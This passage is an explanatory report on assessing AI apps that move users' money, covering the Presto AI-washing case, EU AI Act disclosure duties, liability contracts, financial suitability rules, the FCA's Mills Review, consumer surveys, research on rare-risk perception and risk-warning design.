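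Presto later introduced its own technology and claimed that it eliminated human order taking. In the first version, workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order. One executive complained internally in January 2023 that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70% of orders. Presto had told investors that its system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention, but Presto counted only intervention by restaurant staff.

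The order, issued on 14 January 2025, required Presto to stop breaking securities law. Presto agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, partly because of its poor financial condition (Ropes & Gray, *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration*, 2025).

The SEC was protecting investors, so it explained in its order why an analyst or fund manager would care who owned the technology, but didn't consider whether diners should have known who or what was taking their orders. The law it applied covers false statements made while selling securities, so an app maker that tells its investors the truth can leave its customers uninformed without breaking that law. Lying to customers might still break consumer protection law, but saying nothing about the supplier is much harder to challenge.

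An assessor can learn more from investor documents than from the product. After the SEC began to investigate, Presto named Hi Auto in its annual report for October 2023 and said which customer's restaurants used its technology. An assessor may similarly find the model developer's name in a listed app maker's annual report when the chatbot refuses to give it.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose

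The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give app makers documentation that lets them understand what the model can do and where its limits are, even when neither company has investors to inform. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the inputs and outputs it handles, how to build it into other software, and some information about its training data. Developers outside the EU have the same duty if they offer the model there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the clause that applies the Act to providers inside and outside the EU.

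The list of required details doesn't include the rate of rare failures. Developers of the most powerful models must record detailed test results, but in documentation meant for regulators. Developers of open-source models don't have to inform app makers unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An app maker could receive everything the Act requires and still not know how often the model overstates a user's permission to spend.

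Consumers receive even less information. People must be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and model developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. But the Act gives users of an ordinary chatbot no general right to know which model it runs on, so they may not know whose summary to read.

The EU changed parts of the Act's timetable in 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date when the changes took effect. The main dates for a wrapper are now:

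| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developer informs app makers about a new general-purpose model | 2 August 2025 |
| App maker tells users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Developer informs app makers about a model released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Stricter rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the delay did not affect the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI. The National Law Review reports the later date for high-risk systems. Under the stricter rules for these systems, a company that puts its own name on an existing one takes on the provider's duties, and its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs. That would help the maker of an app that scores loan applicants. An app that only moves spare cash probably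 isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it can empty a current account.

### How contracts shift the loss

Contracts between the model developer and the app maker can do more than any of these disclosure duties to determine which company finally pays. Suppose the family of the child who burned her hand wins €200,000, and the court holds the toy maker and the developer equally responsible. Under the Product Liability Directive, the family can collect the full amount from either company. No contract can reduce their claim, but one can change how the companies divide the cost afterwards. If the courts enforce the contract, the result could be:

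| Contract term | Toy maker's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| No special term | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Developer's liability to the toy maker capped at the past year's fees of €12,000 | €188,000 | €12,000 |
| Toy maker promises to cover the developer's losses from all claims | €200,000 | €0 |
| Developer promises to cover the toy maker's losses from all claims | €0 | €200,000 |

An indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses, is worth only as much as the company that gives it can pay. If the toy maker goes bankrupt, the family can still collect €200,000 from the developer, which then has a claim against a company with no money. A developer that expects to face such claims has a good reason to ask new customers what they are building, but only one of the five developers in PIRG's trial asked.

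The directive has a special rule for small software suppliers. If a toy maker buys a content filter from a small company and agrees not to seek money from that company over defects, the toy maker must honour the agreement. The rule encourages toy makers to use small suppliers' software, but it leaves the toy maker with the full cost if the filter fails. A large model developer doesn't get this protection, and national law determines whether a cap on its liability is valid.

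Contracts matter even more when the loss is purely financial. The user usually has no contract with the model developer, and the directive doesn't give her a claim against it for such a loss, so the app maker may be the only company she can realistically pursue. Suppose a faulty model update costs 1,000 users £2,000 each, and the app maker has to refund the full £2 million. If its contract caps the developer's liability at what the app maker paid in the past year, and that was £50,000, the app maker has to cover the other £1.95 million itself.

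An assessor will rarely see the app maker's contract with the model's developer, but can ask the app maker whether the developer covers losses the model causes, and up to what amount. If the developer covers losses only up to a year's fees, or not at all, users' refunds depend on the app maker's own reserves and insurance.

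## Decide which users the app suits

An app that could permanently lose a user's money suits her only if she could manage without that money. Financial firms already make a similar judgement before recommending an investment, because a suitability rule requires them to recommend only what fits the customer's needs and capacity for loss. Product governance rules apply earlier and require the companies that create and sell a financial product to define whom it is for, share information with each other and review the results. Few of these rules directly cover an AI agent's mistakes, but an assessor can use the same method.

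### Suitability in the US

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, divides suitability into three obligations. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that:

1. The recommendation suits at least some investors. The broker must understand its risks and rewards, and a broker who recommends something without that understanding breaks the rule.
2. It suits this particular customer, given her age, finances, tax status, other investments, experience, goals, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.
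3. A series of recommendations is not excessive when taken together, even if each one would be fine alone.

The third obligation is the most relevant to an agent that trades often. Suppose an agent trades once every working day, and each trade costs $4 in fees and price differences. That comes to about $1,000 a year, so a $10,000 account has to earn about 10% to break even.

The rule also forbids a broker to recommend a commitment that the customer can't afford, and brokers can't disclaim their responsibilities under it.

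For ordinary consumers, this rule has largely been replaced by Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in June 2019 (SEC, *Regulation Best Interest*, 2019). The regulation keeps the same three tests but also requires brokers to weigh costs, avoid putting their own interests ahead of the customer's, disclose fees and conflicts of interest in writing, and end sales contests tied to particular securities (eCFR, *Regulation best interest*). FINRA's older rule still covers customers outside the regulation, such as a small company with a brokerage account.

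Both rules are mainly about the risks of the investment. A global share fund may suit a user even if the agent that buys it sometimes spends her rent money. A broker that urges her to let an agent trade for her may be recommending an investment strategy, which both rules cover, but neither rule mentions software errors. The best-interest duty also applies "at the time the recommendation is made", so a broker could meet it in March even if a model update makes the agent much worse in April.

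### Suitability and appropriateness in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has two tests with confusingly similar names. Britain kept much the same tests after leaving the EU.

The suitability test applies when a firm gives a customer investment advice or manages her investments. The firm has to ask about her knowledge and experience, her finances (including her ability to bear losses) and her objectives (including her tolerance for risk). It can't make a recommendation without this information. Under the detailed rules, the firm remains fully responsible for the assessment when an automated system carries it out.

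The appropriateness test applies when the customer herself chooses a complex product, such as a derivative. The firm checks only whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If she doesn't, the firm must warn her, but she can usually go ahead. The firm generally doesn't have to apply either test to simpler products, such as ordinary listed shares, that she asks for on her own initiative.

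A retired trader with £400 in the bank would probably pass the appropriateness test, because it doesn't cover what she can afford to lose. Someone judging a money app should therefore use the suitability test, even if the user chose the app without advice.

### Product governance and the Consumer Duty

Under MiFID II's product governance rules, the maker of an investment product must define a target market before anyone sells it. Guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, list five things to describe: the type of customer, their knowledge and experience, ability to bear losses, tolerance for risk, and objectives. The maker must also identify groups of people the product doesn't suit.

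The maker then works out what would happen in bad scenarios. The rules give four examples: markets fall, a company involved in the product gets into financial trouble, the product never becomes commercially viable, or demand is much higher than expected. All four could happen to an AI app. The model developer might go bankrupt, or the app maker might sign up a million users and have too few staff to answer their complaints. An app maker should also consider what would happen if an update made the model worse.

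The maker has to tell the seller how the product works and whom it is for, and the seller must report back on its sales, including any to people outside the target market. Both review the product regularly and change or withdraw it if it reaches the wrong people or turns out badly for its intended customers.

Britain's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since July 2023, extends similar duties to most retail financial services. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. If a developer reports in a system card that its model sometimes overstates what users have authorised, a regulated app maker that rents the model can't easily claim that an unauthorised transfer was unforeseeable.

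The Duty also covers bank accounts, so Starling has to consider which customers its assistant suits, even though moving cash into a savings pot requires no suitability test.

Mills finds the Duty straightforward to apply when AI supports a human's decisions, but harder to apply when an agent acts continuously. A user who consented once may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow, and may lose money before she notices. Responses to the review supported keeping the Duty, but firms wanted clearer guidance on how to prove good outcomes in such cases.

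### Two savers and one £2,000 error

An imaginary British app invests its users' spare cash. Every Friday it reads the user's current account, estimates how much she can spare and puts that amount into a low-cost global share fund. The app maker rents the model that makes the estimate.

Suppose 1 transfer in 10,000 costs the user £2,000 that she can't recover, perhaps because the agent buys the wrong product and it collapses. If she makes 52 transfers a year, her chance of such a loss is about 1 in 190 each year. Jo has £400 in savings and Ruth has £40,000. Both have just received £2,000 in wages.

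| | Jo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | £400 | £40,000 |
| Usual investment each week | £10 | £100 |
| Gain in the first year, if the fund returns 5% | About £13 | About £130 |
| Expected cost of errors in that year | £10.40 | £10.40 |
| Position after one £2,000 error | £1,600 short | £38,000 left |

On these averages the app is worth using for both of them, though only just for Jo. But Ruth would be annoyed and could still pay her bills, whereas Jo would have to borrow the missing £1,600. At 40% interest a year and repayments of £100 a month, she would need 22 months to clear the debt and would pay about £565 in interest. That interest raises her expected cost to about £13.30 a year, slightly more than the app earns her.

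A milder error also affects them differently. Suppose the app puts all £2,000 into the right fund the day before £900 rent is due. Ruth transfers £900 from her savings and loses almost nothing. Jo is £500 short, and selling the fund and getting the money back takes several days.

Jo may be more adventurous than Ruth, but that doesn't help her pay the rent. This is why the suitability test treats ability to bear losses separately from tolerance for risk. The app maker can turn the first into a number:

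minimum savings = largest loss + 3 × monthly essential spending

If the app's ordinary code prevents it from investing more than £2,000 in a month, and an alert after each transfer lets the user stop it within that month, the most the user can lose is £2,000. A common rule of thumb for emergency savings is three months of essential spending, which is £4,500 for someone who spends £1,500 a month on essentials. To keep that amount after the largest loss, the person needs at least £6,500 in savings. Ruth has more than six times that, and Jo has far less.

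Lowering the cap to £50 would only cut the minimum to £4,550, so Jo still shouldn't use the app to buy shares. A version that moved £10 a week into her own savings account would suit her much better. If its code enforced that amount, even five bad transfers in a month would misplace only £50, and she could usually move it back the same day.

### The app's target market

The app maker could write its target market like this:

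| | Suitable users | People to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Type of customer | Adults with steady wages who pay their bills from the linked account | Self-employed people who keep tax money in that account, anyone looking after another person's money, and people who pay rent from a second account |
| Knowledge and experience | People who understand that shares can fall and that the app can misjudge an amount | People who think the fund is a savings account |
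| Ability to bear losses | People who could lose £2,000 and still cover three months of essentials | People who regularly use an overdraft, are behind on bills or have too little in savings |
| Tolerance for risk | People who would stay invested if the fund fell by a third | People who would sell in a panic |
| Objectives | People who won't need the money for at least five years | People saving for a house deposit, a holiday or a tax bill |

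Some of the exclusions in the first row have nothing to do with wealth. A rich user who pays her rent from a second account is a bad match because the model has no data on that bill. A target market ordinarily describes customers' needs and finances, but a wrapper's also has to cover the situations in which the model is likely to fail. The app maker may discover more of these situations after launch and have to exclude people who already use the app.

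The app can enforce some of these limits better than a questionnaire would. Before each transfer, ordinary code can check whether the user still has £6,500 in savings and pause the app if she doesn't. A user who keeps her savings at another bank would fail the check unless she linked that account too, which would put more of her data at risk.

If a bank offered the app to its own customers, the bank would be the seller. It would need to know the target market, see the app maker's test results and be told of any change to the model. In return, it should tell the app maker how many users fell outside the target market, how often they reversed transfers, and what they complained about.

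### What the app maker needs from the model developer

The app maker can't complete its risk assessment alone. It should ask the model developer for:

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, effort setting and any backup model | To make sure the tests cover what users will get |
| How often the model guesses when information is missing | To decide when the app must ask the user about a bill |
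| How often it exceeds or overstates what users have authorised | To set limits in ordinary code |
| Weaknesses that the developer has corrected only in its own chatbot | To add the missing safeguards |
| At least 30 days' notice of a change to the model | To test the risky situations again |
| Serious incidents at other customers | To pause the app before the same thing happens to its users |

The app maker still has to estimate the app's own failure rate, and it should report any serious failures to the model's developer so that the developer can warn others.

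A small company that signs the developer's standard contract may get little of this information. The FCA still holds regulated firms responsible for AI services that other companies supply. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator sees a risk of firms depending too much on these suppliers. An app maker that can't learn how its model fails could run more tests, lower the cap, or sell the app to fewer people. If it still can't describe the main risks, it should not let the app move money. A US broker in the same position would fail to meet FINRA's first obligation.

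### Where the rules apply and where they stop

The same model can be subject to quite different rules, depending on who offers it and what it does:

| What the AI does | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Explains diversification | No suitability duty | No suitability duty |
| A general-purpose chatbot recommends a fund to one user | Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply unless the company is a broker, and it is unsettled whether the law on investment advisers does | Outside the FCA's remit, in the FCA's view |
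| A broker's assistant recommends a share | Regulation Best Interest | Suitability test and Consumer Duty |
| A broker's agent buys a share that the user chose | No recommendation, so no suitability duty | Consumer Duty, plus an appropriateness test for complex products |
| An app chooses and buys investments for the user | Duty to act in the client's best interest, under the law on investment advisers | Suitability test and Consumer Duty |
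| A bank's agent moves cash into savings | No suitability duty, because a savings account isn't a security | Consumer Duty, but no suitability test |

On these rules, the imaginary spare-cash app would need a suitability test in Britain, since it invests at its own discretion.

Countries draw the line between advice and information differently. In the United States, FINRA's rule excludes general material, such as basic investment concepts and estimates of retirement income needs, as long as it doesn't recommend a particular security. FINRA has no fixed definition of "recommendation" and decides from the facts and circumstances, according to its FAQ on the rule. In Britain, regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives them information or narrows their options.

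A chatbot can move from guidance to advice within a few messages. A user might ask what a share fund is, then how much of her savings to invest, then which fund to buy. If she has shown the chatbot her balances, its last answer could look much like a personal recommendation. But a company needs FCA authorisation only if it carries out a regulated activity "by way of business", and the FCA's position is that people who use general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, but accepts there are real legal complications. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's remit. Two apps could therefore run on the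 same model and recommend the same fund to the same person, but only one would have to check that the fund suited her.

A customer who tells an AI agent to "buy $200 of Ford stock" has made the decision herself, but if she tells it to "buy something promising in energy every morning", she leaves most of the decision to the agent. If a Robinhood customer connects an outside agent and it picks the shares, the broker can say that it only carried out an order, and the agent's maker can say that it isn't a broker. Unless the law on investment advisers covers that maker, it's possible that nobody has a duty to consider whether the trades suit her.

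### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The "regulatory perimeter" is the boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that don't. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, sets it, and the FCA can recommend changes. Mills concludes that the basic approach is still sound because it depends on a company's activities rather than its technology. But general-purpose chatbots can now influence people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Referral fees and paid placement could make them even more like regulated financial businesses before the rules are updated.

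Regulated firms told the review that they can't offer such personalised help. The closest alternative is targeted support, a recent British scheme that lets authorised firms make pension and investment recommendations to groups of people with similar characteristics. For example, a firm could make a recommendation to people with large cash savings and no investments, while a chatbot could take account of one user's rent, children and plans to move house.

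The review's first recommendation is that the FCA consider examining the scale and effects of general-purpose AI outside the perimeter, across savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills wanted this done within three to six months of the report's publication on 6 July 2026, so by 6 January 2027 at the latest.

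Mills also suggests options short of full authorisation. Under the Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can regulate a specific activity without requiring every company that does it to be authorised. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider seeking direct powers under that regime and under the consumer law that the competition regulator now enforces.

The FCA has moved cautiously. On 2 September, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords had challenged the FCA over whether platforms such as ChatGPT should come within its remit. Eight days later, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the FCA was still considering whether to hold the review.

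Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), a speech at a Bloomberg event. She said the regulator was including six of the seven recommendations in its current work. EconoTimes doesn't name the seventh or say whether the perimeter review has begun. Rusu also asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of financial information and advice from their models, though the FCA set no deadline. Many young investors wrongly believe that the FCA regulates chatbots, and a disclaimer would correct that. But it would give Jo and Ruth the same warning and leave each to work out whether she could afford a mistake.

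On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA says on its page about AI that it doesn't plan extra rules for the technology. Some of the poor practice is close to what product governance should prevent. In *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026), Rusu criticises tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or can't do all that is promised. She also wants firms to include serious AI failures and near misses in their reports of major incidents. For the spare-cash app, a near miss might be a £2,000 transfer that the user cancelled in time.

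### How far the comparison with investments holds

A fund has published rules about what it can buy, and its managers normally have to tell investors before changing them significantly. The model behind an app can change without notice, and a suitability assessment made at sign-up would then describe a product the user no longer has. Product governance rules suit this better because they already require regular reviews, but annual reviews would be too infrequent. The app maker should check the target market again whenever the model changes.

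The size of rare losses is also harder to estimate for an agent than for shares. Investors have decades of share prices to learn from, including a fall of more than half in global shares between 2007 and 2009. An agent may have a few months of records, some from a model it no longer uses. The minimum savings formula therefore uses the largest loss the app's code allows rather than a prediction of the typical bad loss.

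Investors accept the risk of a share fund because they expect a higher return than from cash. The risk that an agent mistakenly spends a user's rent money brings no extra return. A user's tolerance for risk is therefore a good reason to sell her a riskier fund, but not an agent that makes more mistakes.

An app maker can also promise to refund the loss, which a fund manager normally can't do. If the maker promised to repay any wrong transfer within a day, and had the money to do so, the app could suit people with much smaller savings, though they would still need enough to get through that day.

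The most serious objection to strict suitability rules is that they could leave people with no help at all. Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300 billion sits in accounts that pay little interest. Someone like Jo is unlikely to hire an adviser, and might learn a lot from a chatbot that explained her debts and bills. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which specialises in the psychology of investing, doubts that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" will fill the gap. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, he says that firms will need "auditable suitability logic", meaning a checkable record of why a product suited a customer. His company has a commercial interest in that argument, but such a record would also help a user who later complained.

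Mills suggests that regulators could later let firms use AI to give more individual help, if the models improve and the risk of error falls. Until then, an app maker can avoid much of the conflict by withholding particular permissions from people instead of excluding them from the whole app. Jo could use a read-only version that explained her bills and suggested an amount to save, with the £10 weekly transfer as an option. The app would let her invest larger sums only once she had enough savings to survive a mistake.

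## Tell users about rare losses in a way they understand

An app maker may know the largest loss its app allows, roughly how often such a loss happens, and which customers could bear it. That knowledge protects users only if they understand it before they grant permission. Many users start with mistaken beliefs, especially about who would compensate them.

### What users believe

In April 2026, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a current or savings account for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. When asked how far tools like ChatGPT "provide reliable financial information or advice", 26% called them completely or somewhat reliable. Among the 900 people who had already used AI for their finances, 57% did.

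The survey also found that 67% were highly concerned (5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale) that AI in financial services would leave them unprotected if something went wrong. The exact wording of this question is unclear because the published chart has the question about reliability printed beneath it, apparently by mistake.

People can worry about protection without knowing what protection they have. Yonder asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Only 40% of respondents correctly said that none of the listed remedies applied, while 39% didn't know. The other 21% wrongly thought that the ombudsman would take the complaint or that the company would have to consider it fairly.

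Among people who use AI for personal finance, almost the same share (39%) answered correctly, but 41% chose a wrong remedy and only 20% said they didn't know. These users have the most at stake, yet they are about twice as likely as the public to expect help that doesn't exist. Using the tools may give people false confidence, or confident people may be more likely to try them.

Among regular AI users who trust a chatbot to admit what it doesn't know, or to avoid misleading them, 51% said they would probably let an AI act on their finances within preset rules, compared with 21% of regular users who don't trust it in this way. The trusting users were also about twice as likely to think they could complain about bad AI advice (39% against 18%). The customers most willing to hand over control may therefore most need to be told who pays for any losses.

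The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a smaller survey, from 24 July 2026, of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% mistakenly expected compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme or the ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. These figures don't represent the whole population.

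Of the same investors, 73% said that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. Most of them would therefore learn nothing new from the familiar warning that "AI can make mistakes", and about a third would still have a false belief about compensation.

Users also have strong views about where a model comes from. Capelouto reports that in a June 2026 survey by the polling company Public First, 52% of US respondents trusted American models and only 9% trusted Chinese ones. Public First has also polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* puts the net scores (the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them) at +22 for Japan, +16 for the US and −8 for China. According to The Next Web, people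 trusted models from their own country most.

A company whose app runs on a Chinese model therefore has a commercial reason not to mention it. But a model's country of origin is a poor guide to whether the app will pay the wrong bill. If a label gave the country and no other information about risk, many Americans would probably reject a well-tested app built on Qwen and accept a poorly tested one built on an American model.

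### Why a clean record misleads

A user who has had no trouble with her app for a month has learned about it from experience. Psychologists have compared learning from experience with reading stated odds, most famously in Hertwig, Barron and colleagues' *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004).

The researchers gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked. Each press showed one random outcome. When they felt ready, they chose one button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

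One choice resembles the decision to use a money app. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss was slightly higher, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons.

The two groups differed in the predicted direction on all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The button-pressers behaved as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted, and the readers behaved as if those outcomes mattered more. The main reason seems to be that the button-pressers stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. As a result, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability, and many never saw it.

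Researchers still disagree about whether people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen. In *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory* (2006), Fox and Hadar reanalysed the students' choices using prospect theory, a standard model in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The model matched 27% of the button-pressers' choices when it used the true probabilities, and 69% when it used the frequencies each student had seen. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students, who remembered the frequencies they had seen very accurately. On this account, the students weighed the outcomes they saw normally but saw too few of them.

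Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) ran two reanalyses and three new experiments for *The reversed description-experience gap*. Once they accounted for unrepresentative samples, they found that people who learned the odds from experience gave small probabilities more weight than people who read them.

The largest review, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of the gap remained even when the samples were nearly representative. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (2021), Hertwig and Wulff put the gap at 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 points when both were risky.

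For an AI agent, sample size matters far more than the other points in dispute. The original experiment counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and its rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%. If an agent makes one costly mistake in 10,000 actions, a user who gives it five actions a day would have to use it for 3.8 years, or about 6,900 actions, to have an even chance of seeing one. Even if she reasoned perfectly about everything she had seen, she could still have no idea how large the risk is. The app maker can help because it has records from all its users.

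Written odds can mislead too. In the experiment, they made many students too cautious. A notice about a rare loss might similarly frighten someone away from an app that would earn her more than it was likely to cost. The notice should include the benefit and the size of the risk, not just the worst case.

The timing of the notice also matters. Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning influences people more at the start of a decision than after a run of safe experiences. They also cite an analysis of 14 well-known quirks in how people choose between gambles when the odds are described to them. Most disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback, even though people could still read the full odds. A user who takes a notice seriously at first may stop thinking about it after 60 days without a problem.

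A bad experience can have the opposite effect. In one study, young drivers drove less riskily for at least two months after a severe crash, before some of their risky habits returned. Someone who loses $1,000 to a payment agent might similarly stop using every AI money tool for a while, including a read-only budgeting app that couldn't have lost the money.

### Repeated requests for permission

The Yonder survey also tested how people judge an AI's permissions. Each person saw one type of service, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts, in three versions:

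| What the AI may do | Would definitely or probably use it, all services | Moving money between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Make recommendations | 36% | 24% |
| Act, but ask permission each time | 30% | 21% |
| Act alone within preset rules | 20% | 16% |

Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so the last one may have looked worse by contrast with the milder ones. The services were also imaginary, and people often behave differently when a real app could save them time.

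People in the FCA survey expected approval to protect them from errors. For the version that asks each time, the share who thought it would reduce the chance of a mistake was 6 percentage points higher than the share who thought it would increase it. For the version that acts alone, the share who expected an increase was 13 points higher. The survey measured opinions about approval, but not whether people would still read the requests after six months.

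Many people probably won't read every approval request, because each harmless one gives them another reason to approve the next without reading it. If a user gets five requests a day and one in 10,000 is a costly mistake, she will approve about 10,000 harmless actions, over five and a half years, for each one she should have stopped.

Fewer, better-chosen requests would help. Suppose half of the costly mistakes occur in the 2% of payments that are unusually large or go to a new payee, and the app asks only about those. The user then gets a request every ten days, and one request in 400 involves a costly mistake, instead of one in 10,000. She is more likely to read such a request, though the other half of the mistakes would go through without the app asking her.

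One experiment suggests that repeating a warning can make it more effective, at least for a short time. Santorsola, Caferra and Morone (2021), in *The salience of Informed Risk*, gave 177 business students in Italy ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. One group saw no warning, another saw a general warning once at the start, and a third saw it after every choice. The single warning had no detectable effect. Of the students who saw it after every choice, 38.5% left the lotteries, compared with 19.5% of those who saw no warning. The students in the repeated-warning group who stayed also chose the safer option more often.

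The evidence is weak, however. The researchers assigned students to groups by surname, and each student could win less than €10. Students who saw the repeated warning could also change the choice they had just made, so the pause may have mattered more than the words. They saw ten warnings in one sitting, which is very different from seeing 1,800 in a year.

These findings suggest that an app maker should describe the largest loss and let the user set a spending cap on the same screen when she first grants permission, because she is probably paying more attention then than she will later. A cap she sets then will still protect her after she has forgotten the notice.

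### What the warnings on CFDs achieved

The warnings on contracts for difference, or CFDs, are the best real-world test of a numerical risk warning. A CFD is a bet on the price of something the customer doesn't own, such as a share or a currency. With a deposit of £100, she might bet that £2,000 worth of shares will rise, so a 5% fall would wipe out her deposit. Regulators in Britain and the EU require each provider to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lose money.

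Andrade, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Trading is a losing game*, used demo accounts, which trade with pretend money, to check how providers present this warning in the 14 most popular CFD apps in Britain. These apps accounted for 92% of downloads. The stated share of losing accounts ranged from 65.3% to 89%.

Many of the warnings were incomplete or hard to find. Of the 57 the researchers found, 18 (31.6%) left out the percentage, and some of these stated only that "all trading involves risk". Only five of the 14 apps had a warning in their main tabs, and reaching one in a submenu took four clicks on average. More than half of the warnings were at the bottom of the page. Apps may show more warnings to customers who trade with real money, but many beginners form their first impression in the demo.

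The apps also sent messages that could weaken the warning. In one week they sent the researchers 77 emails, almost all with marketing in them. The emails included 101 risk warnings, but three-quarters were in smaller type than the main text and only four were at the top. Tutorials in the apps stressed practice, strategy and emotional discipline, which might persuade a beginner that the 75% who lose haven't studied enough.

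Andrade and colleagues audited the warnings but didn't measure their effect on trading. The loss percentages can't show that effect either, because anyone who reads the warning and decides not to trade isn't counted in them. A provider's figure could stay at 75% even if the warning had stopped half of its potential customers from trading.

The warning's effect is even harder to isolate because the EU introduced it in the same package as a guaranteed limit on customers' losses and a restriction on the incentives that providers could offer (ESMA, 2018). Any later fall in losses might be due to those rules instead.

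The FCA estimates that its protections for retail customers, including caps on borrowing and on losses, prevent nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake. It values this protection at between £267 million and £451 million. The FCA is assessing its own rules, but a customer who can't lose more than her deposit is protected whether or not she reads anything.

A loss percentage also leaves out how much people lose. Finance Magnates' *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading* describes how the broker Ayondo added to its warning that 70.1% of its losing clients had lost less than £100. Losses were much larger in Australia, where the regulator ASIC (2026) counted 133,674 retail clients who lost money on CFDs in the year to June 2024. Their net losses were more than A$458 million, or roughly A$3,400 each.

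A percentage alone would make an AI agent's failures seem less serious than they are. "0.01% of payments go wrong" sounds trivial even if one of those payments could cost the user $2,000. A CFD warning has the opposite problem, because its large percentage may describe small losses. An agent's notice needs to give the size of the loss and the chance of it happening over a period the user can picture, such as a year.

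Research on gambling gives some support for short, factual messages. In *99% of gamblers lose in the long run*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked online gamblers in Britain to rate ten messages. The message in the title scored best overall, and five messages already used in Australia, Belgium and Britain scored worst. But the gamblers rated how the messages made them feel, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone gambled less.

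### Two proposals for AI disclosure

Perault's *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, proposes a standard fact sheet. The developer of a base model would have to list the date the training data ends, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the location of the developer's headquarters, a link to the terms of service and perhaps the model's scores on standard tests. Companies that adapt the model would be largely exempt.

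a16z invests in startups, many of which would benefit from that exemption. Perault's argument for it is that a startup doesn't know how another company trained its model, and that large firms can afford compliance lawyers more easily than small ones. The first point is true, but an app maker does know which model it rents, what its app can do with a bank account and whether it gives refunds. Perault accepts that a law could ask such companies for facts they actually know.

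The larger problem for users of wrappers is that the proposal doesn't require an app to name its model, so someone could have good fact sheets for a dozen models and not know which one applied to her budgeting app.

Child safety groups asked toy companies for something closer to what such users need. Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026) describes a letter, led by Fairplay and PIRG, to the chief executives of six companies, including Mattel, Miko, Curio and FoloToy. The letter urged the companies to publish their answers to questions from two US senators about their safeguards.

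| | AI Model Facts | Letter to toy companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who would disclose | Developers of base models | Companies that sell the toys |
| Model used in the product | No | Yes |
| Testing | Perhaps scores on standard tests | How the company tested the toy |
| Safeguards | No | Yes |
| Customers' data | A link to the privacy policy, where relevant | What happens to children's data |
| Permissions and largest loss | No | No |
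| Rate of rare failures | No | Not specifically |
| Who pays | Only if the linked terms cover it | No |

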